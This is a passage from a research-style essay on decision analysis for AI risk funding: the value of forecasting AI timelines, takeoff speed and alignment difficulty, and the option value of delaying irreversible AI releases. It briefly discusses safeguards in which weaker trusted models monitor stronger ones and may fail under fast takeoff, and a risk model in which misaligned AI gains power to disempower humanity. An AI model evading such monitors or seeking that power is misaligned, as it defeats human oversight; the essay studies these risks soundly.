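| 90% | Short | 0.0045 | 2% |

The values are upper bounds because a real funder can also choose an intermediate schedule. The best schedule for an even mixture of the models gives at least 0.175 and probably more, while the payoff from knowing the right model stays at 0.1925. If the loss from a wrong schedule grew with the square of the error in credence, the EVPI at even credence would be about 0.01, or between 5% and 6% of utility. Cook's results are less smooth, since in the money version a small rise in credence can shift the best schedule sharply towards early spending.

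The bounds apply only to learning which model is right, so 0.0175 is strictly a bound on an EVPPI. Under the short model, AGI could still come in 2025 or after 2030, and a funder that learned the exact year would gain more.

In the capacity version, the same calculation gives an EVPI of at most 0.0105 at even credence, about 6% of utility. That share is smaller than in the money version, even though the largest correction is worth more. The schedule for medium timelines does fairly well under both models, so the funder should follow it until its credence in short timelines reaches about 77%.

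Thinking about timelines also takes time away from other work. Cook gives an example of someone with a credence of 0.6 in short timelines who, after thinking about it, has a 25% chance of ending up at 0.2, a 25% chance of staying at 0.6 and a 50% chance of ending up at 0.8. Choosing between the two schedules, this person would change course only at 0.2. Thinking about timelines is then worth about 0.007, or 4% of utility. If utility measures what each year of work achieves, as in a toy model that Cook calls highly flawed, a 4% gain justifies giving up about 4% of the time left. For someone who expects AGI in ten years, that is just under five months.

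### How far to trust the numbers

Cook was less confident in these results than in the spending model behind them, which has around 40 parameters for the user to guess. The starting sum is especially out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated it as a share of the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, and more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

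Another toy model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also represents all donors as one decision-maker, but its best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. If that is right, the best spending schedules for short and medium timelines are much more similar than in Cook's model, so a forecast would change spending less. The post concludes that short timelines may mean donors should spend faster if its model is correct, but says that the model is not correct.

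Even if Cook's parameters are right, a forecast is worth less to a donor who controls only a little of the money. Cook points out that actual spending was far below the best rate even for medium timelines, so there was a case for raising it whatever one believed about AGI. A small donor should therefore give sooner under either model, so a timelines forecast would not change the decision. The whole community could also have gained more from spending faster than from knowing the timelines. In Cook and Corlouer's middle case, the best schedule beats spending a constant 4% a year by 15% if the median date for AGI is 2040 and by 39% if it is 2030, while the EVPI at even credence is at most 10%.

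The model also assumes that the funder picks a schedule and keeps to it. In practice, a funder that has saved too much can spend faster when AGI looks close, so it would get some of the benefit later even without a forecast today. Money already spent can't be recovered, so early information is more useful to funders that are about to spend heavily.

The model also leaves out some benefits of information. Cook's funder can change only how fast it spends and how it divides money between research and influence, whereas a real funder could also choose different projects. It might pay for university courses if it had twenty years and for emergency plans if it had one. Extra options like these can raise the value of knowing which timeline is right, as with the emergency programme in the earlier example.

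### The 2022 dates and the latest forecasts

The median date in Cook's short model is now weeks away. That model gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2025, and on most definitions AGI did not arrive by then. A funder that started with equal credence in the two models and learned nothing else should therefore now put slightly less than 50% on the short one. But AI has also progressed a great deal since 2022, and forecasters' dates for AGI differ by more than the 12 years between Cook's two medians.

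In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, expects it in 2050. Because of the remaining 20%, the date by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not is later, probably in the second half of the 2050s.

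At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI that can replace a company's whole team of human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. *Broad Timelines* falls between the two groups, with a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

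| | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| *Broad Timelines* | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals, at limited cost | Superforecasters 2047, experts 2050, if before 2100 |

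Different definitions do not explain the gap, because the milestone that demands the most ability has one of the earliest dates. Recent track records favour the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The panel's own short-term predictions were too low as well. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Eighteen months of results do not show who is right about 2050, but they give a funder good reason to put less weight on the panel's dates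 than the number of experts behind them might suggest.

The earlier forecasts are also changing quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that AI would replace human researchers before 2029. By November all of the group's forecasters expected this in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Under their most aggressive model, an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from that estimate had less than a 4% chance.

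A funder that follows this group closely should expect its own credence to keep changing, so further forecasts could still change its plans. However, *Broad Timelines* argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before transformative AI arrives. If so, the EVPI of timelines may be large, but no available forecast can capture most of it. The essay recommends planning for the whole range of dates, with some extra effort on early arrival because the world would be least prepared then.

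Some long projects are worth starting under almost any of these forecasts. The essay estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within that time. Suppose a book would do twice as much good as a quicker project if it has its effect before transformative AI arrives, and no good otherwise. The book is then worth writing unless the chance of AI arriving first is above 50%, so a forecast that raised the chance from 20% to 30% would not change the decision. Someone who accepts the figures from Lifland and colleagues is already near or past that threshold, and would get much more from a better forecast.

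Cook's payoffs therefore need recalculating before anyone uses them to value a forecast today. If the short scenario now means 2027, a funder has about a year to act, and money may achieve little in that time, which reduces the benefit of discovering that timelines are short. If the longer scenario means 2050, savings have much longer to grow, so a funder who spends everything too soon gives up more.

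### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

Some people focus on short timelines even though they think them unlikely, because they expect their work to matter more if AGI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument. It uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

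The usual case for short timelines is that fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI taking over is higher. But longer timelines give people more time to raise money, train researchers and work out what to do. Forethought adds a consideration that it thinks others have neglected. The benefit of preventing a takeover is

$$\text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future if there is no takeover},$$

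and the second factor may also depend on the timeline. Preventing a takeover in 2027 achieves less if a handful of people then seize power anyway.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the analysis, each estimated the second factor by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people then reflect and bargain well. A value of 1 would mean a near-ideal future was certain.

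| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap slightly without changing the order. Both think the future is worth most if the date is 2035. If the date is 2027, AI would probably improve so suddenly that a small group could seize control. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead, and both consider extreme concentration of power more likely under Chinese leadership. They put little weight on the exact numbers, and say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

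If the two dates are equally likely, a person should focus on 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario, using Taylor's figures, or 54% more, using MacAskill's. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. It doubts that funders do, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. People trying to improve the future in other ways should probably focus on 2045, since their work helps only if there is no takeover, and a takeover is less likely on long timelines.

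### What unequal leverage does to the value of a forecast

Cook's utilities treat success as equally good whenever AGI arrives. If success is instead worth 1.5 times as much on medium timelines as on short ones, which is roughly in line with MacAskill's estimates, the loss from wrongly following the short-timeline schedule rises from 0.045 to 0.0675 (where 1 is the value of success on short timelines). The two schedules then tie at a 66% credence in short timelines, up from 56%.

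| Credence in short timelines | EVPI if successes are equal, at most | EVPI if medium-timeline success is worth 1.5 times as much, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| 50% | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
| 60% | 0.0180 | 0.0210 |
| 75% | 0.0113 | 0.0169 |
| 90% | 0.0045 | 0.0068 |

The forecast becomes more valuable only to funders that lean towards short timelines. A funder that puts the probability of short timelines at 25% or 50% already follows the schedule for medium timelines, so a forecast helps it only by showing that timelines are short, which is worth the same as before. A funder at 75% is spending fast and would now lose more if it is wrong.

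At 60%, the funder's best choice depends on the leverage estimate. It should follow the schedule for short timelines if successes are equally valuable, and the one for medium timelines if they are not. Such a funder might learn as much from a study of leverage as from a timelines forecast, and it could also spend its research budget on another uncertainty, the difficulty of alignment. If the longer scenario is 2045 instead of 2035, success in that scenario is worth only about three-quarters as much as success in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and the schedules tie at 49%.

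Leverage also affects who should pay for a forecast. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 2 points with a plan for 2027 or by 1 point with a plan for 2035, while a funder could cut it by 0.5 points with the 2027 plan or 1 point with the 2035 plan. Each plan works only if its date is right, and the two dates are equally likely. The future is worth 1.5 times as much in the later case, so a 1-point cut there counts as 1.5 points. Without a forecast, the researcher should plan for 2027 and the funder for 2035. Learning the date would be worth 0.75 points to the researcher, who has a 50% chance of gaining 1.5 points by switching to the 2035 plan. It would be worth only 0.25 points to the funder, who has a 50% chance of gaining 0.5 points by switching to the 2027 plan.

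A plan usually has some value even if its timeline is wrong. Forethought notes that urgent work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that could take up other problems if AGI comes later. If the researcher's plan for the wrong date still did half as much good as the plan for the right one, learning the date would be worth 0.375 points, half as much as before.

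## Comparing timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

A funder that can afford only one study has to choose between AI timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. The answer to one of these questions could make a large difference to how well things go without changing what the funder should do, so the funder shouldn't choose based on the size of that difference alone.

### A fact that affects both options equally

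In another invented example, a funder is choosing between technical research on alignment and work on governance. The payoffs, in points of risk reduction, are

$$\text{technical} = 6 + 4d + t - 2f, \qquad \text{governance} = 5 - 1.5d + 2t - 2f.$$

Here *d* is +1 if alignment is easy and −1 if it is hard, *t* is +1 if timelines are long and −1 if they are short, and *f* is +1 if takeoff is fast and −1 if it is slow. The three variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Technical research averages 6 points and governance work averages 5, so the funder should pay for technical research.

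A fast takeoff costs the funder 4 points whichever option it chooses. For governance work, that is more than the 3 points that depend on alignment difficulty. But learning the takeoff speed is worth nothing, because it moves both payoffs by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged:

$$\text{technical} - \text{governance} = 1 + 5.5d - t.$$

The EVPPI of takeoff speed would still be zero if a fast takeoff subtracted 40 points. Timelines affect the gap but can't reverse it. The gap is 2 points if timelines are short and zero if they are long, which would leave the funder indifferent. If alignment is hard, however, governance work is better by 4.5 points. The funder has a 50% chance of learning this and switching, so the EVPPI of alignment difficulty is 2.25 points. Learning all three facts would also be worth 2.25 points, because once the funder knows whether alignment is easy,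 learning about timelines or takeoff speed wouldn't change its choice.

In his talk *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) says that a variable people are not trying to change matters to their decisions only if its value would affect which work they want to do. His example is timelines of five years versus fifty.

When different values of a parameter call for different work, Cotton-Barratt compares the options by multiplying the ratio of the values' probabilities by the ratio of the options' leverage, each assuming its own value is correct. If a fast takeoff is half as likely as a slow one, but preparing for it would do three times as much good if it happened, then preparing for a fast takeoff is 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for a slow one.

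### When takeoff speed changes the plan

Takeoff speed affects the choice if it helps or harms one option more than the other. Taylor and MacAskill discuss how it might in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*. A slow takeoff would give institutions more warning of problems, and perhaps the help of AI systems that people could still control. It would also help technical work, because many safeguards use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these safeguards are less likely to keep up if capabilities rise quickly.

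It is not obvious which kind of work would gain more. Suppose governance work would, and the last term in its payoff is −4*f* instead of −2*f*. Governance work is then better by 1 point if takeoff is slow, so learning the takeoff speed is worth 0.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill also expect takeoff to be slower if timelines are long. If a slow takeoff is 75% likely under long timelines and 25% likely under short ones, even a timelines forecast becomes useful, because it gives evidence about takeoff speed.

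| EVPPI of | Original payoffs | Slow takeoff helps governance more | Takeoff also tends to be slow when timelines are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Timelines | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takeoff speed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All three together | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Alignment difficulty still ranks first only because the example gives it such a large effect on the gap. For other decisions, takeoff speed could easily rank first. Taylor and MacAskill point out that a slow takeoff might leave a long period in which funders can buy the labour of human-level AI researchers without having to find and train people. Suppose that saving money for that period would cut risk by 10 points if takeoff is slow and by 1 if it is fast, while spending now would cut it by 6 either way. If the two speeds are equally likely, saving cuts risk by 5.5 points on average, so a funder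 should spend now, but learning the takeoff speed would be worth 2 points. A researcher with no money to save does not face this choice and might have no use for the forecast.

Takeoff speed may also affect which danger to work on. Taylor estimates that if the United States gains a decisive lead in AI, the risk of a coup there is about 22% if AI research is fully automated in 2027, 10% if in 2035 and 7% if in 2045. The risk falls partly because later takeoffs are likely to be slower. These are rough personal guesses, but they suggest that evidence of a fast takeoff should matter more to a group deciding whether to work on preventing coups than to one that would work on alignment regardless.

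### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, proposes a way to value research on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) that compares programmes by cost-effectiveness, meaning how much each dollar lowers the annual probability of catastrophe. This avoids having to put a price on preventing a catastrophe, for which published estimates run from $10 billion to infinity.

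Suppose that without research a decision-maker would choose a programme that costs *c*₀ and lowers the probability by *r*₀, and that after research they would choose one that costs *c*₁ and lowers it by *r*₁. The research is worth buying as long as the second programme is still at least as cost-effective as the first when the cost of the research, *w*, is added to its bill. The most that the research can be worth is therefore given by

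$$\frac{r_1}{c_1+w} = \frac{r_0}{c_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = c_0\,\frac{r_1}{r_0} - c_1.$$

Barrett's version of EVPI is the average of *w* over many simulations.

Barrett's example has two programmes. Tracking and deflecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from asteroids that telescopes can easily see. A year's supply of food for all of humanity costs $1.8 trillion and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from those asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. He ran 10,000 simulations with nuclear war included and again without it.

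| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| More cost-effective on average | Food stockpile | Asteroid tracking |
| Simulations in which the other programme is better | 20% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

The second value is surprisingly high, given that research is 200 times less likely to change the choice without nuclear war but is still worth a fifth as much. *w* is zero when the same programme is best before and after the research, so the whole $400 million comes from about ten simulations, in which *w* must average about $400 billion.

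In those simulations the stockpile removes roughly 290 times as much risk as asteroid tracking, for 240 times the cost. Removing that much risk at tracking's cost per unit would take $2.2 trillion, so the formula counts this as a $400 billion saving from the research. But no amount of spending on tracking could achieve that, because tracking can't remove more than the whole asteroid risk. The decision-maker would also have to spend $1.8 trillion instead of the planned $7.5 billion, and Barrett assumes that budgets are no obstacle. When nuclear war is included, the research instead leads the decision-maker to switch from the stockpile to tracking, and the calculated saving averages only about $10 billion per switch.

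An ordinary EVPI calculation would compare what the decision-maker could achieve with the same resources, with and without the information. Suppose the budget is fixed at $7.5 billion and the decision-maker can buy a small part of the stockpile for a proportionate share of its benefit. If tracking's price is again used to convert risk into dollars, the value of the information falls by a factor of 240, to about $1.7 million. Fixing the budget also solves the problem that led Barrett to use cost-effectiveness, because the decision-maker, like the charitable funder in the earlier examples, can measure payoffs in points of risk without putting a dollar value on a life.

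Barrett also writes that research can have positive value even if the best programme is expected to stay the same, which is impossible under the ordinary definition. His formula gives such research positive value only if the research is expected to make the programme look more effective or cheaper. Nobody can consistently expect that, because the possible estimates after the research must average to the present one.

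The example is more useful as a warning against too narrow a scope. The stockpile looks like poor value when an analysis covers only asteroids and comets, but good value when it also covers nuclear war. Similarly, an analysis limited to AI takeover could undervalue a measure that also helps to prevent coups or engineered pandemics. Barrett suggests modelling all the major catastrophic risks roughly, then using the value of information to decide which parts to study in more detail.

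### Which step towards catastrophe to study

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied a similar idea to AI alone. The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires a series of steps. For example, people must have strong incentives to build advanced AI, aligned systems must be harder to build than misaligned ones, and misaligned systems must gain enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps, assuming that AGI is invented and that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

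Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each took the answer to each of the six questions from a person separately chosen at random, then multiplied the answers. A single low answer makes the result small. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and the sixth answer cannot raise it. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, compared with an ordinary average of just under 10%.

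Bates concludes that funders should move resources from questions such as when AI will be created to questions such as whether alignment is easy. Two years earlier, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, had written of the "tremendous value" in reducing uncertainty about timelines. Neither work calculates the value of a timelines forecast. Bates's survey did ask when people expected AGI, but all six steps in the model assume that AGI already exists, so the simulations don't use those dates. Bates later built a model that did include dates. In that model, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, but the model included no decisions that a forecast could improve.

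The essay is also inconsistent about which step matters most. Its summary calls the ease of alignment the best early sign of a low-risk world. But its analysis compares the answers behind simulated worlds with a risk below 3% and those with a risk above 35%, and there the essay concludes that containment is the most informative step. Containment means whether people could stop misaligned AI from growing powerful enough to disempower humanity. It also accounts for most of the disagreement between the 14 self-described experts and everyone else. The experts gave AI a 76% chance of reaching that level of power, compared with 57% for the whole group.

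Both rankings are based on how well an answer predicts the risk. To calculate a value of information from either, Bates would also need actions and payoffs. The essay does sketch two plans: giving up many of AGI's economic benefits if the risk is high, and treating it much like a natural pandemic if the risk is low. It suggests that knowing which plan to follow could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary protection.

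A rough calculation shows when that could be true. A $1 trillion programme that breaks even at a 3% risk would be worth adopting given an average risk of nearly 10%. If the safer half of Bates's worlds have an average risk of 1%, the programme would return only a third of its cost in them, so a government that learned it was in one of those worlds would save about $670 billion by cancelling. The chance of learning this is about 50%, so the information is worth about $330 billion. But a cheap measure that breaks even at a 0.01% risk would be worth adopting in nearly all of these worlds, so the same information would be worth almost nothing. Bates accepts much of this, saying that most measures that were cost-effective before the analysis still are, and that it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 10% while so many good options remain unfunded.

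### Objections to Bates's distribution

A government that used the 1.6% figure would reject the $1 trillion programme, so the choice of average matters. Several readers objected that a geometric mean is the wrong basis for a decision. One imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, and people who used it would refuse the bet. Bates replied that both averages are only summaries of the distribution, and admitted that he had no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean here. If the simulated worlds are real possibilities, the expected benefit of a programme depends on the ordinary average, though a geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's forecasts.

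Other readers pointed out that people's answers to different questions may be correlated. Suppose one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.6%. The effect was smaller but still substantial in the real survey, where keeping each respondent's answers together raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. The results also depend heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed them at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%, and Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

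Carlsmith's model also makes catastrophe depend on every step going wrong. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, argues for the opposite structure, in which catastrophe is the default and many things have to go right to prevent it. If people gave the same spread of answers about six things that must all go right, Bates's method would put the geometric mean chance of *survival* at 1.6%. Bates replied that Carlsmith's was the only published quantitative model and that critics should publish their own, but agreed that the choice of structure needed a separate study. Merging some steps to leave four made very low risks less common without changing the geometric mean much, but that test still assumed that every remaining step was required for catastrophe.

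A more basic difficulty is that the spread between Bates's simulated worlds comes from disagreement among survey respondents, and does not show how far research could reduce the uncertainty. One reader described two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The first believes survival will depend on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second believes alignment is either very easy, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or very hard, with a 99% chance. Research on alignment could show the second person which world they are in, if it produced results in time, but the first can learn nothing until the toss. They give the same answer in a survey, so Bates's method cannot distinguish them. The $330 billion above therefore depends on the assumption that a study could reveal which simulated world is the real one.

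### Changing the date instead of forecasting it

People can also try to change timelines. Cotton-Barratt called them a bad target, saying that a good one is a variable that matters to the outcome, that people can affect, and that they know whether to increase or decrease. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tries to settle whether people should lengthen or shorten timelines. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could remove.

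McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about 1 percentage point, which amounts to assuming that the problem would take 50 years to solve. Under these assumptions, a year's delay reduces the total risk if it adds less than 1 percentage point of risk from other sources. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year.

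This comparison depends on alignment difficulty, because each year of research achieves less on a harder problem, but not on when superintelligence will arrive. Even if alignment would take 500 years instead of 50, a year's delay would still lower AI risk by 0.1 points, a thousand times the natural risk it adds. Whether delay lowers total risk is in doubt only if human inventions such as synthetic biology add about as much risk each year as the delay removes. A government deciding whether to delay might therefore learn more from a study of engineered pandemics than from one of AI timelines.

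## Slowing down in order to learn

Delay can also give people time to find out how dangerous an AI system is before they release it. The extra time is most valuable when nobody can undo the release, because anything people learn afterwards comes too late.

### A release that nobody can undo

In an invented example, a developer has a new AI system with a 0.3 chance of being harmful. If the system is safe, it is worth 10 points in each of two periods. If it is harmful, releasing it in either period does 30 points of damage, and the developer cannot reverse the release.

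| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 |

If a developer waits and learns nothing, it would expect to lose 2 points by releasing the system in the second period (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30), so it never does. Waiting is therefore the best plan if the developer will learn something by waiting, and the worst if it won't.

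If waiting brings no information, the developer should release the system now whenever the chance of harm is below 40%. That threshold falls to 25% if waiting would reveal whether the system is harmful. Waiting for a study that never flags a safe system as harmful, but detects only half of the harmful ones, is worth 2.5 points. The study would have to detect more than 78% of harmful systems for waiting a whole period to be better than releasing immediately.

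Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the general argument in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a tract of land that people can preserve or irreversibly develop. Let *B*(0, *θ*) be the second-period benefit of leaving the land alone and *B*(1, *θ*) the benefit of developing it. Someone who preserves the land at first, and will learn *θ* before choosing again, gains

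$$E\left[\max\{B(0,\theta),B(1,\theta)\}\right]-\max\{E[B(0,\theta)],E[B(1,\theta)]\}.$$

Economists call this the quasi-option value. It is the EVPI of the second-period decision, and people who have already developed the land get none of it. In the developer's case it is 7 points, because waiting is worth 7 points with the information and 0 without it.

Investment theorists use a different measure, which compares the best plan when waiting is possible with the best plan when the developer must commit today. The difference is 7 − 5 = 2 points, the most the developer should give up for the chance to wait and learn. The two measures agree only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning, though Fisher treats them as equivalent. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) explains that the quasi-option value measures the value of learning, assuming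 that people wait, while the investment measure is the net value of waiting.

Neither value has to be large. The OECD's cost-benefit analysis chapter *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proved that the prospect of better information never makes a totally irreversible step more attractive. Only someone who has not yet taken the step can use the information, so it can raise the value of waiting but not the value of acting. Epstein also showed that the effect on partly irreversible steps can go either way. If a firm buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows the price of its product, expecting better information can lead it to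 buy either more machines or fewer. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) replies that the usual case for caution holds more widely than this suggests, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

### Adopting AI over decades

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back. Society learns by waiting, because the longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever happen.

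If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output the sector would get today, where *Q* is output and the subscripts *N* and *O* mark the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss, which multiplies the credence *μ* that a disaster is coming by its yearly rate *λ* and by the probability *η* that the sector gets stuck. The brackets give the size of the loss, where *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, *ρ* is the discount rate and *g* is a growth rate.

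Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safest sectors should switch after | about 18 years | about 9 years |
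| All sectors should have switched after | about 40 years | almost 60 years |

The top row comes from putting their numbers into the rule, and the bottom row is their own result. With faster growth, the safest sectors adopt the technology sooner but the most dangerous ones adopt it later. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and it makes the distant future so productive that losing a few years of benefits matters less. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

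Learning explains only part of these delays. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so at first there is no gain to justify any risk. If it started out 30% better, the safest sectors should switch immediately. The model also leaves out risk aversion, and it measures damage in units of output, which suits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction.

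Companies left to themselves would switch too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Taxing every sector at the same rate slows adoption without correcting the order. A rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from switching until a set date can correct it, though regulators would need to know roughly which sectors those are.

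### Harms that appear only in use

In that model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI. In his two-period model, the probability of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts AI.

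If people can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours speed. Let *b* be the benefit per period, *d* the gross damage per period if AI is harmful, and *β* the weight on the second period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below *b*/*d*. With learning, full adoption now has a positive expected payoff if

$$\mu<\frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{d+\beta b}.$$

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus sign, which I use here. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could withdraw a harmful system after one period, halving the damage to 15 points. With *b* = 10, *d* = 25 and no discounting, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 40% to 57%. At the original 30% chance of harm, releasing now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 15 = 9.5 points, more than the 7 from waiting for a perfect study.

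Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. An optimist who would otherwise adopt everywhere may hold back a little, and a pessimist who would otherwise refuse may accept a limited trial to learn from it.

A trial helps more when harm shows up sooner. Suppose the developer can release its irreversible system to some users first, with benefits and damage proportional to their number. If a trial with a tenth of users always revealed harm, it would be worth 6.8 points, almost as much as a perfect study. If the same trial had only a 10% chance of revealing harm, as Gans's model assumes, small trials would help little. The best plan would be to release to 89% of users first, which would be worth 5.1 points, barely more than the 5 from a full release.

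In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues against pausing AI development but recommends more small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage. He thinks laboratory tests work well when their results carry over to ordinary use, as they often do for drugs, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as it might for AI in schools. His argument for speed concerns harms that societies can survive and correct, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and doesn't extend to an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

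### Regulating before the evidence arrives

Governments face the same choice, sometimes called the evidence dilemma. *Radical Optionality* argues that a government that acts too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while one that acts too late may no longer be able to govern the technology.

If a government holds off regulating until it has more evidence, companies keep releasing systems in the meantime, so its choice corresponds to immediate release in the developer's example rather than to waiting. Whether that choice is wise depends on where the evidence will come from and whether the government can reverse what happens before it arrives.

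| Best plan in the developer's example | Tests can reveal harm | Only use can reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release is irreversible | Wait for the tests: 7 | Release to 89% of users: 5.1 |
| Developer can withdraw the system after one period | Release now: 9.5 | Release now: 9.5 |

Being able to withdraw a harmful system is worth 4.4 points when the harm can be discovered only through use. That supports the recommendation in *Radical Optionality* that governments build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. Regulation can also be irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where waiting avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

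### Two weeks, six weeks or three months

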